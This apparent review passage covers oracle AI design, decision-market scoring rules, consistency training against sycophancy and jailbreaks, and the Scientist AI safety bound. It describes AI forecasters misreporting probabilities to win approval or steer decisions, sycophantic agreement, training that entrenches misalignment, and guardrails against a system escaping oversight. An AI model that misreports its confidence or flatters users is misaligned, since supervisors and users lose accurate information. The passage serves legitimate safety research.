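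Almost a year later, Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* awarded the counterfactual prize to Wei Dai. Armstrong thought the best ideas for this design used it to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced without the oracle. Wei Dai suggested having it predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the oracle's answer stays hidden, people write their posts as usual and a program measures how closely the prediction matches them. This suits the design because the predicted posts can contain good ideas even if nobody ever writes them. One commenter asked what would happen if another AI system had written some of those posts to manipulate people.

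Two entries shared the low-bandwidth prize, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. In William_S's entry, people list possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI system, and the oracle picks the one most worth pursuing. They spend equal time on that criticism and a random one, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. In Wei Dai's entry, the oracle says where police should search for evidence of the most serious crime in progress, and its reward depends on how serious their findings are. The oracle names only a place, but whoever defines "serious" decides whom the police search. Armstrong also gave cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw with overlapping forecasts.

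### When the answer decides what to do

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts by influencing which action someone takes. In the example of the tenant choosing between two letters, the oracle could gain by understating the better option. Hudson gives an example, originally from Othman and Sandholm (2010), in which the oracle prefers the more predictable option.

Suppose a landlord can fit a new pump, which has a 50% chance of fixing the heating, or a new valve, which has a 25% chance. He will buy whichever has the higher forecast, and the oracle's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens. If it forecasts honestly, he buys the pump and its expected score is $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. If it claims that the pump has only a 20% chance, he buys the valve, and its honest forecast for the valve earns

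$$0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75 \approx -0.56$$

which is better, so the landlord gets the worse repair.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. One remedy, as with the two letters, is to give every option some chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how this works in a decision market, where people trade on forecasts about each option and the prices guide the choice. If the landlord picks the valve 1% of the time and multiplies its score by 100 when he does, the valve counts as much on average as if he always tried it. Nobody can then gain by changing which option he picks. But he has to follow through whenever the valve is chosen, and few people will commit to a dangerous repair even 1% of the time. Very small chances also require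 huge amounts of training data.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the random choice by scoring forecasts against evidence that the decision maker already has. The landlord might have a private test result for one of the parts and ask forecasters to predict what the test would show for each part. The forecasters' reward doesn't depend on what he buys, but the test must be informative and he must report its result truthfully.

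Hudson's own remedy uses two oracles and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. For each option, the landlord believes the more favourable forecast. If one oracle gives the pump a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%, he still buys the pump. The dishonest oracle's expected score is −0.92 and the honest one's is −0.69, so the dishonest oracle loses by 0.22 (calculated before rounding). An oracle that overstates the valve's chances also loses, because he buys the valve and the exaggerated forecast scores worse than the honest one.

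In Hudson's simulations, a forecaster trained without this competition became more accurate about the actions people took but less accurate about actions in general, and its users' results stopped improving. With the competition, both kept improving. However, the proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities, and the simulations had only eight possible actions. Forecasts for options that nobody takes may remain inaccurate.

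### When the forecaster wants a particular decision

These remedies assume that an oracle cares only about its score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an oracle that also gains from approval. An AI agent might be in this position if it needs permission to act and reports how confident it is in its own plan.

Suppose a supervisor wants to approve plans with at least a 60% chance of success. The agent faces a squared penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and approval is worth 0.04 to it on the same scale. Overstating a probability by 0.20 raises its expected penalty by 0.20², or 0.04, so the agent will exaggerate by up to 20 points to reach the bar. If the supervisor sets the bar at 60%, plans with a 40% chance get through. If she sets it at 80%, exactly the right plans pass, although an agent that reports 80% may believe anything from 60% to 80%. To choose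 the right bar, she needs to know how much the agent values approval. If approval is worth more than 0.16, even a bar of 100% lets bad plans through.

Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, considers a manager who may gain or lose from a factory expansion in ways that the firm can't see. Suppose the firm asks her only for a forecast of demand, and the same two private stakes are possible whatever her forecast. The firm can then guarantee a truthful answer only by ignoring the forecast when it decides whether to expand. Cowgill's remedy is to ask about her stake as well and make a payment depend on the result. In one example, the manager pays the firm one unit if it expands and demand turns out low. If she thinks high demand is 70% likely, she expects to pay 0.3 units if the firm expands, so she wants the expansion only if it is worth at least that much to her. It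 is unclear what could serve as that payment for an AI system.

### Who decides which outcomes count

Even honest forecasts can lead to a bad decision if the questioner asks about the wrong outcomes. In an example from Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, a company must decide whether to replace its software:

| Outcome | Value to the company | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
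|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has the higher expected value, 7.60 against 7.45 for the new. But a manager who wants the upgrade can get it by leaving one distinction out of the question and asking only whether each system will meet its target or fail. The new software has a 75% chance of success, against 70% for the old. If the company then values each group of outcomes at its simple average, the new software comes out ahead, at 7.75 against 7.40.

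Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single oracle supply the right distinctions, because the company can't tell what a simple list has left out. They use two oracles instead. One proposes a list of outcomes and gets a larger reward for a shorter list. The other may split an outcome into finer ones, and if the split changes the company's decision, it gets a large reward taken from the first oracle. The first oracle's safest strategy is to include every distinction that matters to the decision and no others. They also tried the method on language models, which used it to choose a few tests that helped a weaker model judge which of two programs was better.

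The remedy protects the company from a badly chosen question, but something still "matters" only if it would change what this company does. If a major failure would harm only the customers and the company doesn't care, distinguishing it from a minor failure won't change what the company does, so neither oracle is rewarded for mentioning it.

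## Training a system to ignore the wording

A developer can also try to train the system itself not to be influenced by wording. One approach is to train an ordinary chatbot to answer a slanted prompt the way it already answers the plain version. The other is the Scientist AI design, in which a new kind of predictor would treat whatever the questioner writes as evidence to weigh. Researchers have tested the first approach on many models, but the second is still mostly theory.

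### Copying the plain answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic procedure:

1. Ask the model a plain multiple-choice question and save its answer, including any reasoning.
2. Pick one of the options at random and add a remark in its favour, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Train the model to give the saved answer when it sees the prompt with the remark.

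If $x$ is the slanted prompt and $y$ is the saved answer, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives to the saved answer. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 10% and 0.1 when it is 90%. Nobody needs to know the right answer, because the formula compares the model only with its earlier self. This makes the method cheap, but it is also its main weakness.

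Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, then measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured that answer. For answers the user suggested, the figure fell from 23 percentage points to 3. It also fell to 16 for a control model trained on plain questions and its own answers, so some of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. The method also helped with eight influences not in the training examples, where the average fell from 43 to 27 (38 for the control). When asked "Are you sure?", the model changed half of its correct answers before training and 17% afterwards.

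The training hardly weakened other influences. The effect of a wrong argument in the prompt fell only from 67 points to 59, and the order of the options mattered almost as much as before. A multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order, so there is no neutral version to copy. The model also answered no more consistently than before when Chua and colleagues paraphrased each question ten ways. Resisting a suggestion such as "I think it's B" therefore seems to be a separate skill from giving the same answer to two wordings of one question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses rewording by generating paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make models answer wrongly. Fine-tuning on these paraphrases made answers to reworded questions more accurate.

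At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models. They also tried matching the model's internal activity instead of its words. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Activation consistency training minimises

$$L = \operatorname{average}_{l,t}\, \lVert h_{l,t}(\text{slanted}) - h^{0}_{l,t}(\text{plain}) \rVert^2$$

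where $h_{l,t}$ is the list for layer $l$ and token $t$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable.

The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

| Model | Before training | After matching words | After matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
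| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models gained roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini started much higher and gained at most about three. Accuracy on ordinary exam questions changed by no more than 2.5 points in any model. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers saved from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. The saved answers should therefore come from the model being trained.

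### Where the user puts the opinion

In this research, the training examples usually resemble the tests, which can make the improvement seem broader than it is. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, checked this on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four versions of the training, including the method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which rewards a model for choosing the option a user suggests about as often with the suggestion as without it. The suggestion always came at the start of the training prompts.

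All four versions weakened suggestions placed before the answer options, but most did much less when the suggestion came after them. In Llama, matching internal activity removed 82% of the influence of wrong suggestions before the options but only 17% after them, even for suggestions that had originally been about equally strong. A tenant who ends her message with "I'm sure it's dangerous" might therefore influence a chatbot trained this way more than one who begins with it. Training with suggestions in four different positions made the word-matching version work at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama it halved the benefit at the start.

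The training also left the mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues knew of a small group of attention heads that carry a suggestion to the answer, much like the opinion heads described earlier. Resetting those heads to their values on the plain prompt corrected 60–91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

Ordinary instruction training, which is simpler, can sometimes do as well. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models against frustration instead of sycophancy. Ordinary instruction training improved resistance on unfamiliar sycophancy questions by 9 points. Word-matching consistency training improved it by 5.8 points, but made resistance to misleading arguments 14.4 points worse.

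### When the plain answer is wrong

Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers "yes" when a tenant asks plainly whether her boiler is safe. Consistency training teaches it to answer "yes" however she words the question, even when she correctly says that the boiler is dangerous. Before the training, she might have been warned by getting different answers to two wordings, but afterward comparing the answers would reveal nothing.

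In the data that Gupta and colleagues used, the user's suggestion was right for 239 of the 1,213 training questions. Gemma's plain answer differed from the suggestion on 144 of those 239, and Llama's on 114. In these cases, the word-matching method trained the model to reject a correct suggestion and repeat its own mistake.

Irpan and colleagues warned that the method assumes the model behaves well on plain prompts, and that if the model doesn't, the method could make it consistently unsafe. For harmful requests, they kept only examples where the model had refused the plain version. A developer can filter for refusals fairly easily, but filtering for correct answers requires an answer key, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

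Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already sycophantic. They first fine-tuned models on maths problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Matching internal activity then raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, and reduced it in only two of twenty runs. Matching words raised it by 10 points on average, though this could be due to chance. Africa and Mani explain that these models' answers to plain prompts were often already sycophantic, so the training copied the sycophancy.

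Consistency training does not entrench every fault. The same methods sharply reduced some others, such as cheating on tests. The danger is probably smaller for an ordinary chatbot, because across the methods tested, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the pretrained versions of Llama but had almost no net effect in the versions already tuned as assistants.

### Recording a claim as a claim

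The Scientist AI design records what people write separately from whether it is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of Company X, which claims that its product is safe. This claim would enter the data only as a statement the company made on a certain date.

Bengio and colleagues divide all training records into factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something, and where and when. If it is unclear which label fits, the labelling system should choose communication act.

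Whenever the data contain a claim, training must also include the claim's truth as a possible explanation for why somebody made it. A component called the Explainer generates such explanations, and the predictor gives each one a probability. For example, the tenant may have written "my boiler is dangerous" because it is dangerous, or because she wants a new one.

Some invented numbers show the difference between the two forms. Suppose 10% of boilers like hers are dangerous. Tenants call a dangerous boiler dangerous 90% of the time, and a safe one dangerous 60% of the time. The probability that she writes "my boiler is dangerous" is then

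$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.63$$

This answers a question about what people would say, which is different from whether the boiler is dangerous. Once she has written the sentence, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.09/0.63, or about 14%, that the boiler is dangerous. Her statement is only weak evidence of danger because tenants in this example so often write it about safe boilers.

A question in factual form should get the 14%. Bengio and colleagues' main reason is that one fact can explain many records, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims by different people. A model that represents the fact can account for the data more compactly than one that learns each speaker's habits separately. The fact and the content of claims about it are also expressed in the same words, so what the predictor learns from measurements should carry over.

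They present this as an assumption that developers must test in any real system, for instance by checking whether answers in factual form stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question. The assumption looks weakest where nearly all the records are claims rather than measurements. If every source repeats the same mistake about old boilers and no inspection contradicts it, "this is true" and "people believe this" explain the records equally well. The predictor could then give the popular answer to the factual question.

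### Training that ignores consequences

The design's second element is a rule that no training step may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rules out training on users' ratings. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true, since a version could succeed by causing the events it predicted.

The training objective depends only on a fixed set of records and some starting assumptions. These determine one correct probability for every question, called the Bayesian posterior, and the objective reaches its minimum only when the predictor gives those probabilities. If a forecast later causes a bank run, developers may add the run to the records for a later training round, but training doesn't reward any predictor for causing it.

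The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it gains nothing by preferring one effect to another. By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggested having the system forecast a world where it doesn't exist or its answers have no influence, an approach closer to the counterfactual oracle.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. If two possible futures are equally likely and differ only in how chance turns out, swapping them should make no difference to training. Their example is a number that moves one step left or right at random, with published predictions influencing the direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. The symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

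### The safety bound

No real training run reaches the ideal predictor, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous one along the way. They choose a specific harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and put the predictor behind a guardrail that withholds any answer that would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the risk of that harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers raise the risk by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers.

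They then group all possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the ideal. The bound is

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left side is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after $t$ steps of training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

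The proof takes only a few lines. The overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, and no band can exceed the product on the right. Showing that the two quantities are small is harder, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 people, which requires the guardrail to miss the danger 100 times for each person, or 10,000 times in total. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ makes all of them. This calculation is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a single misunderstanding about what harms patients could cause thousands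 of them. Bengio and colleagues expect such broad errors to move a predictor into a different band, but the bound depends on the worst band, so a cluster of dangerous predictors in any band would weaken it.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training contains no signal towards harmful outcomes, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Experimenters could disprove this by finding many dangerous predictors after training, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The safety argument also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, since many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

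### What the design leaves open

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for labelling sources but don't give a method for doing it. A sales brochure mislabelled as a measurement would enter the records as a fact. They also plan to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model, so a developer couldn't simply add the design to a current chatbot. Their claims about accuracy are about what happens as data and computing power grow without limit.

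The guarantees do not cover hostile questions or instructions hidden in text the system reads. They also exclude the two cases mentioned earlier, people who misuse honest predictions and agents built on top of the predictor. The bound therefore limits goals that arise inside the predictor, but not those its questioners bring to it.

### Which routes each approach closes

Both approaches do more about wording than about the other two routes by which a questioner's goal can enter. Consistency training weakens the effect of the hints it trains on, mainly where they appear in the training prompts. Scientist AI could in principle do much better, because its predictor gives probabilities only for statements that are true or false. "Isn't my boiler dangerous?" would have to become something like "This boiler will fail a gas safety inspection before 31 March", and the tenant's opinion would go into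 a separate record of what she wrote. But the person or program that rewrites the question could still slant it by choosing which event stands for "dangerous".

Neither approach stops a request from giving the system a goal. After consistency training, a chatbot will still answer "How can I get my landlord to replace the boiler?" with a plan. A scaffold around a Scientist AI could still use its forecasts to build such a plan, and the guardrail would allow an ordinary persuasive letter.

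Training the system to ignore the wording does nothing to stop the tenant from quoting only the answers that help her. If anything, a more honest oracle makes her letter more persuasive, because her landlord will find each quotation harder to dispute.

### What a system loses by ignoring the asker

Training a model to resist a questioner's suggestions can make it resist the useful ones as well as the harmful ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong on their own. Before training, the models followed a suggestion on more than half of these questions, whether it was right or wrong. Consistency training reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions by about the same amount.

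Whether this is a good trade depends on how reliable the user is. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model answers correctly by itself. Let $r$ be the lost benefit from correct suggestions (on questions the model gets wrong) divided by the reduction in harm from wrong ones (on questions it gets right). If the user's mistakes are independent of the model's, training improves accuracy only when the share of the user's suggestions that are right is below

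$$\frac{a}{a + r(1-a)}$$

In seven of the eight combinations of model and method that Gupta and colleagues tested, $r$ was between 1.1 and 1.4. With $r = 1.2$, a model that is right 70% of the time benefits from the training if its user is right less than about 66% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 88%. The training is therefore more worthwhile for a strong model with ordinary users than for a weak model with expert users.

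Other experiments found similar drawbacks. After Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes deliberately. Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training, to stop Gemini 2.5 Flash from obeying disguised harmful requests. Its compliance fell from 67.8% to 2.9% in one test, but in another the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The second test had only 105 requests, all of which resembled harmful ones, and milder settings caused less damage.

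Training against agreement can also produce needless disagreement. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which two larger reasoning models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer after training similar to the word-matching kind. Instructions can have the same effect. Bhalla and Gligorić's made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with users because they had expressed a view. The newer models that agree less when a question ends in "right?" may be another example.

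Gupta and colleagues tried to make the training more selective by using the correct answers to choose which examples to keep or change. This mostly weakened the models' resistance to wrong suggestions too. They cite a more promising experiment in which the user's suggestion was right half the time and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct answer. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right. The method needs an answer key, so it suits exam questions better than most of what people ask a chatbot.

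Scientist AI would keep the asker's statement and weigh it. In the earlier example, the tenant's sentence raised the probability of a dangerous boiler from 10% to 14%. Suppose a gas engineer writes the same sentence, and engineers call a safe boiler dangerous only 5% of the time. The probability then rises to 67%. A system that ignored who was writing would give both people the same answer. But anyone can type "I'm a gas engineer", so the system would also have to estimate how often that claim is true.
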